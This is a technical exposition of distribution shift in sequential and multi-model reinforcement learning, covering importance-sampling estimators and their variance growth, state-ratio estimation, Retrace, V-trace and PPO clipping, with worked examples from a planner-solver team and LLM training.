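# Importance sampling, replay buffers and fresh resampling as remedies for distribution shift in sequential and modular reinforcement learning

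## How an update changes the states that come next

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The agent's behaviour determines its training data, unlike a photo classifier, which trains on the same photos however much it has learned. When an update changes that behaviour, it also changes the situations the agent will meet, so older records show those situations in the wrong proportions. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift and have three main remedies. Importance sampling reweights old records so that they can be used in place of new ones. A replay buffer stores old records and mixes them with recent ones. Fresh resampling discards the old records and collects new ones after each update. The choice between these remedies arises for single agents in games and robotics,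 language models that learn from rewards, teams of models that learn together, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a second model that has learned people's preferences.

### States, policies and the state distribution

At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, which is everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward. A policy, usually written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; today a neural network usually computes it. A rollout is one recorded run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.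 J(π) is the average return of policy π.

Language models fit the same scheme. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action as the next token, a word or piece of a word. A rollout is a prompt with its finished answer, and often the only reward comes at the end, such as 1 if the answer is correct. Each new state is the old text plus the chosen token, so unless the model calls outside tools, its own choices determine every state after the prompt.

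How often does an agent find itself in a given state? The state distribution, or occupancy, records this, and it depends on the policy. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the standard definition:

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in state s at step t when it acts by π)

The sum runs over all steps from t = 0, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. Apart from the discounting, d^π(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in s.

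The behaviour policy is the one that generated the data, and the target policy is the one the developer wants to train or evaluate. Data are on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy otherwise, so a single update to the target policy turns a batch of on-policy data into off-policy data. The advantage A^π(s, a) is how much more return the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and then following π than from following π from the start. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that state.

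### One update, two changes

An update to the network's weights directly changes the probabilities of actions in particular states. It also indirectly changes the state distribution d^π, because different actions lead to different states. Suppose a delivery robot learns to turn left more often at one junction. It will now spend more time in the left corridor, including rooms where its behaviour has not changed, and its old records contain few examples from those rooms.

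A policy update changes which states the agent visits, but it leaves the environment itself unchanged. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of mismatch, which ordinary policy optimisation produces, from shifts in which part of the data-generating process changes, such as the physics of the environment or the rule that assigns rewards. Reweighting by the ratio of two policies can correct a shift caused by the policies, but it doesn't account for a change in the environment, such as a floor becoming slippery.

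A small experiment by Nie suggests that the source of the states has an effect separate from that of the teacher. Nie fine-tuned a copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model so heavily on school mathematics that its accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.0% on mathematics and from 43.6% to 36.4% on a general-knowledge test. This degraded copy then taught a student, which wrote the beginnings of answers and trained on the teacher's continuations. The student scored 46.6% and 43.0%, better than its teacher on both tests. Nie's explanation is that the teacher still gave useful guidance from the states the student reached, while the data no longer included the bad states the teacher reached on its own. The experiment covered only one small model and one training task, and Nie deliberately used extreme settings in the run that damaged the teacher, so the states may not account for the whole difference.

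To say how large a change is, researchers mostly use two measures. The total variation distance between two probability distributions p and q is

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common, and it equals the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

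KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a))

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average, over samples from p, of the log-ratio of p's probability to q's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It has no upper limit, and it generally differs from KL(q‖p). Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance (TV) is at most the square root of KL/2. Theorems about states tend to use TV, whereas training algorithms tend to limit KL, so the inequality is used to turn a KL limit into the TV bound a theorem needs. Such a limit on how far one update may move the policy is called a trust region.

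### What a better policy is worth

The performance difference lemma states exactly how much a new policy π′ gains over an old policy π. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, credit it to Kakade and Langford's work of 2002. In the notation above it reads

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π(s, a)], with s drawn from d^π′ and a from π′

The new policy's improvement in expected return over the old one equals the average advantage of its actions, measured under the old policy and averaged over the states the new policy visits, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). This factor turns an average per step into a total. The new policy is better if, in the states it visits, it tends to pick actions that were better than the old policy's average.

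The average is taken over d^π′, the distribution of states the new policy actually visits, and there are no data from d^π′ until someone runs that policy. Schulman and colleagues therefore optimised a substitute that scores the new policy's actions over the old policy's states. The substitute is very accurate for small updates. A policy's average advantage over itself is zero in every state, by definition, so the average advantage of a slightly different policy is small. The error from using the wrong states is this small advantage multiplied by a small shift in the states. Their bound on the error grows with the square of the largest total variation distance between the policies, so halving that distance reduces the bound to a quarter.

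### How far the states can move

The shift in the states has a bound of its own. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SAT*, a method for training teams of language models, use it in this form for any bounded function f of the state:

|E[f] under d^π′ − E[f] under d^π| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · (largest TV between π′ and π in any state) · (maximum of |f|)

The function f can be any quantity averaged over states, such as the chance of success from a state or a reward model's error in that state. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 18. If the new policy's action probabilities are within 0.01 of the old ones in total variation in every state, and f stays between −1 and 1, then the average of f can change by at most 18 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.18.

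The proof by Achiam and colleagues shows where the factor comes from. At one step, the old and new policies assign different probabilities to actions, so their distributions over the next state differ by at most 2 × TV in total absolute difference. This difference appears one step later, so it is multiplied by γ. It then persists, and its discounted effects on later steps multiply it by at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Their version of the bound is also tighter because it replaces the largest distance in any state with the average distance over the states that the old policy visits, which a developer can estimate from existing rollouts.

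Both versions describe a worst case, in which every small deviation leads to new states and the agent never returns. For long tasks, the bound soon becomes uninformative. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their simulated robot experiments. With that value, the same distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 3.98, but two averages of a quantity between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 2.

In text generation, the length of the answer takes the place of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose an update changes a language model's next-token probabilities by 0.01 in total variation at every position. One can pair the random draws of the old and new models so that they choose the same token at least 99% of the time. Over 100 tokens, the two models then produce the same text with probability at least 0.99^100, or about 37%, so in up to 63% of the paired texts the new model reaches a state that the old one did not.

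Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how this change in states affects the error bounds for the substitute objective. They took an answer of 4,096 tokens, a reward between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token. The classical bound on the error is then 1,677. KL adds up along a text, so by Pinsker's inequality total variation grows only with the square root of the length, which lowers the bound to 35. If the KL over the whole answer also stays at 0.01, the bound falls to 8.2, still several times the largest possible reward. Bounds like these explain why long rollouts are more fragile than short ones, but for answers of this length they are far too loose to predict the actual error.

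### A planner and a solver

For example, a team might consist of two models, a planner and a solver. The planner reads each task and sends it to the solver by route A or route B, which might be two ways of breaking the task into steps. The solver succeeds on 50% of the tasks that arrive by A and 80% of those that arrive by B, and these rates do not change. At first the planner sends 90% of tasks by A and 10% by B. After an update, it sends 30% by A and 70% by B.

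Before the update, the team succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. After the update, it succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.71. Estimating the updated team's success rate directly from the old rollouts gives 0.53, which is 0.18 too low.

The performance difference lemma also gives 0.18, which matches the bound in the earlier example only by coincidence. Under the old planner, the average value of a task was 0.53, so route A had an advantage of 0.50 − 0.53 = −0.03 and route B had an advantage of 0.80 − 0.53 = +0.27. The average advantage under the new planner's choices is 0.3 × (−0.03) + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.18. The factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out because there is only one decision and no discounting. This is a very large update. The total variation distance between the old and new planners is 0.6. The KL divergence from old to new is 0.79 nats, and the corresponding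 upper bound on total variation from Pinsker's inequality is 0.63.

Importance sampling corrects the estimate without new data. Each rollout gets an importance weight, which is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The weight is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for a task done by route A and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for one done by route B. The weighted average is 0.9 × 1/3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 7 × 0.8 = 0.71, the correct value.

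Weighting the old rollouts makes the estimate less precise. Among 1,000 old rollouts, about 900 went by A and 100 by B, and those 100 now supply 70% of the estimate, so a lucky or unlucky streak among them changes the result a great deal. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, estimates this loss of precision. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) uses it to judge each training batch. Here it is 1,000² / (900 × 1/9 + 100 × 49) = 1,000,000 / 5,000 = 200, so the 1,000 rollouts are worth about as much as 200 from the new planner. The formula is a rule of thumb because it leaves out the rewards. With many decisions in a row, the ratios multiply, and the loss can be far worse.

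A replay buffer that holds equal numbers of old and new rollouts, without weights, gives an estimated success rate of (0.53 + 0.71)/2 = 0.62. This is the success rate of a planner that sends 60% of tasks by A and 40% by B, but neither the old nor the new planner splits tasks that way. The buffer halves the error and requires half a new set of rollouts.

With fresh resampling, the developer runs the new team on 1,000 tasks and gets an estimate of 0.71, with a standard error of 0.014. With 200 runs, the standard error would be about 0.03. The estimate needs no correction, but each run requires a planner call and a solver call, and the developer must do a new set of runs after the next update.

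In the example, the update changes how often the solver reaches each state but not its action probabilities, so weighting only the solver's actions makes every weight 1 and leaves the estimate at 0.53. For the solver, the factors 1/3 and 7 are state ratios, the part of an importance weight that corrects for reaching a state more or less often. The same problem arises in text generation. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual weight on a single token corrects the choice of that token after a given beginning but does not correct the distribution of beginnings.

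### Where the mismatch comes from

Developers rarely set out to train on another policy's data, but they end up doing so for several practical reasons. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) sort the main ones by splitting a token's importance weight into two factors. The first compares the software that generated the token with the software that trains on it, at the same network weights. The second compares the current network with the one that generated the token, both in the training software, and so reflects staleness, which one can measure as the number of learner updates between the policy that produced a rollout and the one learning from it.

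The simplest cause of staleness is taking several gradient steps on one batch. Generating answers is slow, so developers produce a large batch at once and split it into mini-batches, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes for its own model. Only the first mini-batch is on-policy. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a study of models that learn to use a search engine, kept the mini-batch size at 16 and raised the batch size from 32 to 512, so the number of mini-batches per batch rose from 2 to 32. Qwen3-8B generally got worse as the batch grew, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed no consistent trend. The two models also used different prompt formats, which may partly explain the difference.

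Delay is another cause. In synchronous training, the generating machines sit idle while the trainer computes an update. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the common solution, in which the generators keep using the previous weights while the trainer prepares the next ones. The data are then at least one update old. Zheng and colleagues note that when new weights arrive in the middle of a long answer, several versions of the model can each write part of it.

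Even with identical weights and no delay, the generating and training software produce different outputs because they round differently. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) distinguishes three causes: differences in numerical precision, in low-level routines (kernels) and in the order of additions. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, amplify the mismatch because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network.

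These numerical differences behave differently from staleness. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately on models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that were learning arithmetic puzzles. A generator that stored its weights in a coarse 8-bit format differed from the trainer by about 0.02 nats per token, which hardly changed during training. When the generator instead kept its initial weights for all 40 training steps, the gap grew about a hundredfold because the trainer kept updating. Small constant differences can still add up over a long answer, where the 8-bit generator's total came to 8.9 nats, a factor of more than 7,000 in the probability of the whole answer.

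Li and colleagues also list sources of distribution shift that careful engineering can remove. Some generators sample only from the most probable tokens but report probabilities that do not match that restricted sampling. Converting tokens to text and back can yield different tokens. If the system filters answers by reward, the remaining batch no longer represents the policy's behavior. Fakoor and colleagues name another source, which is data that the learner did not generate, such as demonstrations or other models' rollouts.

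The remaining source is an update to another module, as in the planner's case. Xie and colleagues observe that when one agent in a team changes, so does the distribution on which the next agents act. The same thing happens to a reward model when the policy it scores changes. This shift may not show up in a module's own staleness log. The solver was not updated between the old rollouts and the new ones, so its log would show zero staleness even though the share of tasks reaching it by route B rose from 10% to 70%.

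## Importance weights and why their variance grows

The weights of 1/3 and 7 in the planner example come from an identity that holds for any two probability distributions. Suppose the data come from a distribution q, but a developer wants the average of some quantity f under another distribution p. Then

Σ p(x) · f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side multiplies and divides by q(x), which leaves the value unchanged. It is an average over q, so we can estimate it with samples from q if we weight each one by p(x)/q(x). *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied this identity, already a classical tool in statistics, to policies.

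The identity requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is. For policies, this means the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. Precup and colleagues required slightly more, that the behaviour policy give every action some probability in every state. A text generator that samples only from the most probable tokens violates the identity's condition if the updated model gives any probability to a token outside that set.

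For a whole rollout, the weight is simpler than one might expect. The probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel. With b for the behaviour policy and π for the target policy, this leaves

W = product over all steps of π(a|s) / b(a|s)

A developer can therefore compute W from the action probabilities alone, without any model of the environment.

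### Estimators built from the ratios

The most direct estimator multiplies each rollout's return by W and averages the results. It is unbiased (right on average) at any sample size and converges to the true value as data accumulate, but a single rollout with a very large weight can shift the average substantially.

Self-normalised importance sampling, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts. A large weight then appears in the denominator too, and the estimate stays within the range of the observed returns. The estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. With only one rollout, the weight cancels and the estimate is that rollout's return, which on average equals the old policy's value.

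Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios of the actions that came before it. Dropping the later ratios keeps the estimator unbiased because, in any state, the average ratio under the behaviour policy is Σ b(a|s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s) = Σ π(a|s) = 1. It also usually lowers the variance, since the later ratios only add noise. But when the only reward comes at the end of an answer, as in much language-model training, every ratio comes before it, so none can be dropped.

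Precup and colleagues compared these estimators on 100 random environments, each with 100 states and two actions. The target policy took the first action 80% of the time. The plain estimator was slow and noisy, and self-normalising helped a lot. Per-decision weights did fairly well in the long run when the behaviour policy chose evenly between the actions, but poorly when it took the first action only 20% of the time. The best method overall used no ratios and filled in value estimates for the actions the behaviour policy did not take. Surprisingly, combining per-decision weights with self-normalisation worked badly. Later researchers have rated that combination the most practical of the family, but they normalise each step separately, whereas Precup and colleagues divided by one sum over all steps.

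Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts returns. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it from single decisions to sequences. Let Q̂(s, a) be the predicted return after action a in state s, and V̂(s) its average over the target policy's actions. Working backwards from the last step, the estimate is

V(t) = V̂(s_t) + [π(a_t|s_t)/b(a_t|s_t)] · [r_t + γ · V(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

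The doubly robust estimate starts from the prediction and applies the ratio only to the prediction's error, so large ratios multiply small numbers when the predictions are good. The estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are bad, because the ratio-weighted average of Q̂ equals V̂ and the two cancel. Setting Q̂ to zero everywhere gives the per-decision estimator. The estimator is called doubly robust because, when the ratios are also estimated, only the ratios or the predictions need to be right.

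On Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must drive out of a valley, Jiang and Li's estimator was more accurate than the plain and self-normalised per-decision estimators for all four target policies they tried. Even with a crude constant guess for Q̂, it beat both most of the time. On a sailing task, the self-normalised estimator did just as well as Jiang and Li's for two of the four policies. Even with a perfect Q̂, their method reduces only the variance that comes from the policy's choice of actions. The weights still multiply the randomness in the environment and the rewards.

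The planner example shows the size of these effects. It has one decision, so per-decision and whole-rollout weights coincide.

| Estimate of the updated team's success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 old rollouts, plain weights | 0.059 |
| 1,000 old rollouts, self-normalised weights | 0.029 |
| 1,000 old rollouts, doubly robust with exact predictions | 0.028 |
| 1,000 fresh rollouts, no weights | 0.014 |

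Plain weights do badly here because the number of old tasks that took route B varies by chance. If 110 took it instead of 100, the plain estimate rises from 0.71 to about 0.76, because each extra task has a weight of 7. The self-normalised estimate rises only to about 0.72, because it is divided by the sum of the weights, which also grows.

Jiang and Li state that all these estimators are guaranteed to be unbiased only if the target policy was not derived from the data used to evaluate it. A learner that takes several gradient steps on one batch violates this requirement after the first step, because the policy has already adapted to chance outcomes in that batch. The prediction model also needs separate data, so Jiang and Li fit it on one half of the rollouts, apply it to the other half, and then swap the halves.

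### Effective sample size

The effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², equals the number of rollouts n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. Importance weights average 1, so in a large sample the effective sample size is about n / (1 + Var(w)), which is a share 1 / (1 + Var(w)) of the rollouts. In the planner example the variance of the weights is 4, which gives the share of one fifth found earlier. How reweighting behaves on long rollouts therefore depends on how Var(W) grows with the number of steps.

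### Growth with length

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, give a formula under simple assumptions. Suppose the logarithms of the per-step ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ². Each ratio averages 1 under the behaviour policy, which forces the mean of its logarithm to be −σ²/2. After t steps, log W is normal with mean −tσ²/2 and variance tσ². For a normal variable X with mean m and variance v, the average of e^(2X) is e^(2m + 2v). Therefore

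E[W²] = e^(−tσ² + 2tσ²) = e^(tσ²), and Var(W) = e^(tσ²) − 1

The effective share of the sample is then e^(−tσ²). If σ = 0.1, an update typically changes the probability of the sampled token by about 10%, and the effective share is 37% at 100 steps, 0.7% at 500 and 0.0045% at 1,000. A million old answers of 1,000 tokens would be as useful as about 45 new ones. Cai and colleagues allowed answers of up to 20,000 tokens in their experiments. To keep the share at 37% at that length, σ would have to be about 0.007.

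The weights become very unequal even though their mean stays at 1. At 1,000 steps with σ = 0.1, the median weight is 0.007. Half of the total weight belongs to rollouts with weights above 148, and only about one old rollout in 1,300 has a weight that large. A batch of 1,000 has a 46% chance of containing none of them. If rewards are positive, the plain estimate from such a batch will usually be far too low. The effective sample size will also be too high, because it is computed only from the weights in the batch.

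### Does the growth depend on independence?

Real log-ratios are neither exactly normal nor independent, but assuming normality changes the result little in an example from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018). An agent moves around a ring of states. Suppose the behaviour policy steps clockwise with probability 0.6 and the target policy with probability 0.4. The ratio takes only two values, 2/3 and 3/2, so its distribution is far from normal. The exact calculation still shows E[W²] growing by a factor of 1.167 per step, close to the 1.171 given by the normal formula. After 100 steps the variance of W is about 5 million. Liu and colleagues also proved that self-normalising does not remove the exponential growth.

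Independence can be dropped altogether. Let v(s) be the variance of the action ratio in state s. Because the ratio averages 1 in every state, whatever happened before,

E[W² after step t] = E[(W² before step t) · (1 + v(s_t))]

If v(s) ≥ v > 0 in every state, the variance of W grows at least as fast as (1 + v)^t − 1, even if the steps depend on one another. Steps where the two policies agree don't add to the variance. The planner changed one decision and the solver changed none, so the variance stays at 4 however many steps the solver takes. Likewise, a position where a language model gave the same token a probability near 1 before and after the update adds almost nothing.

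Dependence can also increase the variance. Suppose an update leaves half of all answers unchanged and gives the other half σ² = 0.02, keeping the average at 0.01. At 1,000 tokens the effective share falls to about 0.0000004%, some 11,000 times smaller than when the change is spread evenly. The formula e^(tσ²) − 1 therefore describes the kind of growth fairly well, but using an average σ from training logs can greatly underestimate its size.

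Cai and colleagues measured the ratios while training a language model with GRPO, a common method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The ratios for single tokens stayed fairly stable throughout an answer, but the product of the preceding ratios drifted further and further from 1. This confirms that small changes accumulate in practice, although it doesn't test the normal model or its exponent. When they used the full product as the weight in training, the run became highly unstable, which is why practical methods clip, truncate or average the ratios.

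### The exact off-policy gradient

To improve a policy, a learner needs the gradient of J(π), the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises the return fastest. Cai and colleagues write out the exact gradient for data from a behaviour policy b:

∇J(π) = Σ_t E[ d_t^π(s)/d_t^b(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) · A^π(s, a) ]

Here d_t is the distribution of states at step t, and the average is over the states and actions in the old data. The first factor is the state ratio, and the second is the action ratio. ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the advantage determines how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one.

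Just before an update, π and b are the same and both ratios are 1. As the policies diverge, an algorithm that uses only the action ratio still learns how to act in the old mix of states. In the solver's gradient, for example, route B tasks would still have 10% of the weight instead of 70%. The advantage in the formula is also that of the target policy, so estimating it from the final reward of an answer sampled from b requires the ratios of the later tokens as well.

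Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested action ratios alone in a different task. They trained a model to explain the behaviour of an agent playing a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. This training requires states in the same proportions as the finished agent encounters them. Using only the agent's training history, they weighted each stored state by the ratio for the action taken there. This lowered the error, but fresh data from the finished agent gave a clearly better result. The gain from weighting is a little puzzling, because the action ratio averages 1 in every state and so, with unlimited data, would leave each state's share unchanged. One possible explanation is chance gaps in a finite history, where many actions occur once or never.

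### Estimating the state ratio directly

Many different histories can lead to the same state, so an estimator can replace the long product with its average over those histories. Suppose the planner's team ends every task with a closing step that is identical for both routes. Among old rollouts, 90% arrive there with a weight of 1/3 and 10% with a weight of 7. The state ratio for the closing step is their average, 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 7 = 1, so an estimate of what happens there needs no correction. Liu and colleagues show that, in general, the state ratio times the action ratio is the average of the full weight W over all rollouts that pass through a given state and action at a given step. Replacing a varying quantity with its average cannot increase the variance. In the ring example, both policies visit all states equally often in the long run, so the state ratio is 1 and the weight is either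 2/3 or 3/2, with a variance of 0.17 at any length.

The state ratio is not in the logs, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from a balance condition. In the long run, the share of time a policy spends in a state equals the flow into it from all other states. Dividing by the old policy's shares gives a condition on the ratio w:

w(s′) = average of w(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s), over the old transitions that arrive in s′

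In a large environment, the data may contain only one arrival in any given state, so the method cannot check the condition state by state. Instead, it multiplies the discrepancy by a test function f(s′) and averages over the whole dataset. For the true ratio, this average is zero whatever f is. The method therefore looks for the w that minimizes the largest average discrepancy over a rich set of test functions. If that set includes the target policy's value function, the largest average discrepancy also bounds the error in the estimated reward.

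On a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, this method was almost as accurate as running the target policy itself. It became more accurate with longer rollouts, while ordinary importance sampling became less accurate. It also did well on pendulum-balancing and traffic-light control tasks. The behaviour policy in the taxi test was a mixture of the target policy and a version from slightly earlier in the same training run, so the behaviour and target policies were probably quite similar.

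Liu and colleagues need the action probabilities of a single, known behaviour policy. *DualDICE* (2019) removes this requirement with a change of variables. The function x(s, a) that minimises

½ · (average of x² over the stored data) − (average of x over the target policy's states and actions)

is exactly the ratio of the two distributions. The difficulty is the second average, for which no data exist. Now write x as ν(s, a) − γ · E[ν(s′, a′)], where ν is a new function and the target policy chooses a′. Summed along a rollout with discounting, the terms cancel in pairs, and only (1 − γ) times the average of ν at the first step remains. The method can compute this from starting states and the target policy, so it never needs to know who generated the stored data. The trick works only for γ below 1, a restriction that *GenDICE* (2020) lifts. The approach also combines with a prediction model,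 as in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019).

### Why text gains nothing from merging

In text generation, a state contains everything written so far, so only one history leads to it and averaging over histories has no effect. Cai and colleagues show that the state ratio at token t is then the product of the ratios of all earlier tokens. An estimator of the state ratio would at best recover this product, which it was meant to avoid. Some texts could be treated as equivalent, such as two derivations that have reached the same equation, but this would bias the estimate whenever the model continues them differently.

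Jiang and Li derived a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when every history is its own state. The limit sums, over all steps, the squared product of past ratios times the variance that the environment adds at that step. When different histories can lead to the same state, the squared state-action ratio replaces the squared product, and the limit is never higher and often much lower.

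The limit depends on randomness in the environment, so it does not prove that every estimator must fail on long texts. When a model writes text without tools and a fixed program grades the answer, the chosen token determines the next state, and the limit is close to zero. In principle, a doubly robust estimator with perfect predictions would have no variance from the weights. However, a developer who could perfectly predict the updated model's success after every possible beginning of a text would already have the estimate they were looking for.

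### States that no one visited

Every method so far redistributes weight among the states in the data, and none can add a state that the data lacks. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) treats this limited coverage, alongside the mismatch between distributions, as a basic difficulty of learning from a fixed dataset. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the behaviour policy visits every state with positive probability.

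Importance sampling can fail in a finite sample even when the old planner gave every route a positive probability. Suppose it had sent only 0.1% of tasks by route B. The condition for importance sampling holds, and the weight for such a task would be 700. But among 1,000 old rollouts there is a 37% chance that no task went by route B. The plain estimate of the updated team's success rate would then be about 0.15, and the self-normalised one about 0.50, against a true value of 0.71. The self-normalised estimate looks more plausible but contains no information about route B. Its weights are all equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible. The only warning in the data is that the average weight is 0.30 when it should be close to 1. A developer can tell from this that something is missing, but has to send tasks by route B to find out how well the solver does on them.

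## Clipped and truncated weights in practice

Over long rollouts, exact importance weights give estimates that are right on average but too noisy to use. Practical methods cap the weights, shrink them or drop some samples, which makes training steadier but introduces a small systematic error. How much this error matters depends on where in the calculation the cap is applied. Here w denotes the action ratio π(a|s)/b(a|s).

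### Retrace: a cap that changes only the speed

Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, put several older methods into one formula. Each method keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return after action a in state s, and corrects it with errors that appear later in old rollouts:

new Q(s_0, a_0) = Q(s_0, a_0) + average of Σ γ^t · (c_1 · … · c_t) · δ_t

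δ_t = r_t + γ · (average of Q(s_{t+1}, a) over the target policy's actions) − Q(s_t, a_t)

The error δ_t compares the prediction at step t with the reward plus the prediction one step later. The factors c, called traces, determine how much a later error changes an earlier estimate. Setting c = w gives ordinary importance sampling, whose variance grows with the length of the trajectory. Retrace, proposed by Munos and colleagues, sets c = λ · min(1, w), where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, so a product of these factors never exceeds 1.

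This cap does not bias the answer. If Q is the target policy's true value function, δ_t averages zero after every state and action, and multiplying it by a smaller trace keeps that average at zero. Munos and colleagues proved that, for any two policies, if every trace lies between 0 and w, each round of exact updates shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With traces near 1, the error can shrink much faster. The theorem assumes exact averages and a separate entry for every state and action, which a neural network does not have.

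Clipping each ratio at 1 slows learning. If two successive ratios are 1/3 and 7, their true product is 7/3, but Retrace with λ = 1 clips the 7 to 1 and passes back only a third of the later error. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) identifies this as a general weakness of cutting traces step by step, because a later high ratio cannot restore what an earlier low one removed.

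### V-trace: two caps with different effects

Many learners estimate only V(s), the value of a state, and not the value of each action in it. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, needed a correction for such learners. Their system ran many copies of an agent in parallel, and the policy in training was often several updates ahead of the copies that gathered the data. The correction, V-trace, uses the target

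v(s_0) = V(s_0) + Σ γ^t · (c_0 · … · c_{t−1}) · ρ_t · [r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

where ρ_t = min(ρ̄, w_t) and c_t = min(c̄, w_t). The caps ρ̄ and c̄ are settings that the developer chooses.

V(s) is an average over actions, so the error in brackets averages zero at the target policy's values only if ρ_t reweights the old actions to match the target policy. Capping ρ_t changes the mix of actions, so the learner converges to the value of a different policy, which picks each action in proportion to min(ρ̄ · b(a|s), π(a|s)). The c factors only propagate errors back to earlier states. At the solution, those errors already average zero in every state, so c̄ affects the speed and variance of learning but not the solution.

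The planner example shows how much ρ̄ can change the success rate V-trace learns. The old planner sent 90% of tasks by route A and 10% by route B, and the new one sends 30% and 70%. With ρ̄ = 1, the capped shares are min(0.9, 0.3) = 0.3 and min(0.1, 0.7) = 0.1, which rescale to 75% and 25%. V-trace would learn a success rate of 0.575, much closer to the old planner's 0.53 than to the new one's 0.71. With ρ̄ = 3, the shares are equal and the learned rate is 0.65. The learned rate matches the new planner's only when ρ̄ is at least 7.

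Espeholt and colleagues tried capping V-trace's importance weights at ρ̄ = 1, 10 and 100, and got their best results with 1. They also compared V-trace with uncorrected learning and with a simpler method that weights only the current action in the policy gradient and leaves the value estimates uncorrected. V-trace scored highest on three of five tasks in simulated 3D worlds, and on four when half of each batch came from a replay buffer. On a goal-finding task, adding the buffer raised V-trace's average from 229 points to 251, while uncorrected learning fell from 95 to 85. The simpler method stayed competitive as long as the data were nearly fresh.

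V-trace corrects for how the old policy acted after reaching a state, but not for how often it reached that state, so its policy gradient still averages over the states the old policy visited.

### The clipped objective

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes a different approach and limits how much the learner can gain by changing an action's probability. It builds on the substitute objective from trust region policy optimisation, which multiplies each old action's advantage by w. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced each term of that objective with

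min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) moves w to the nearer end of the interval if w lies outside it, and ε is typically 0.2. The values below are for an action with advantage +1 and one with advantage −1.

| Ratio w | Term when A = +1 | Term when A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7, gradient active | −0.8, gradient stopped |
| 1.1 | 1.1, gradient active | −1.1, gradient active |
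| 1.3 | 1.2, gradient stopped | −1.3, gradient active |

A good action stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a bad one once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. If an action's probability has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum preserves its gradient, so the learner can undo the mistake.

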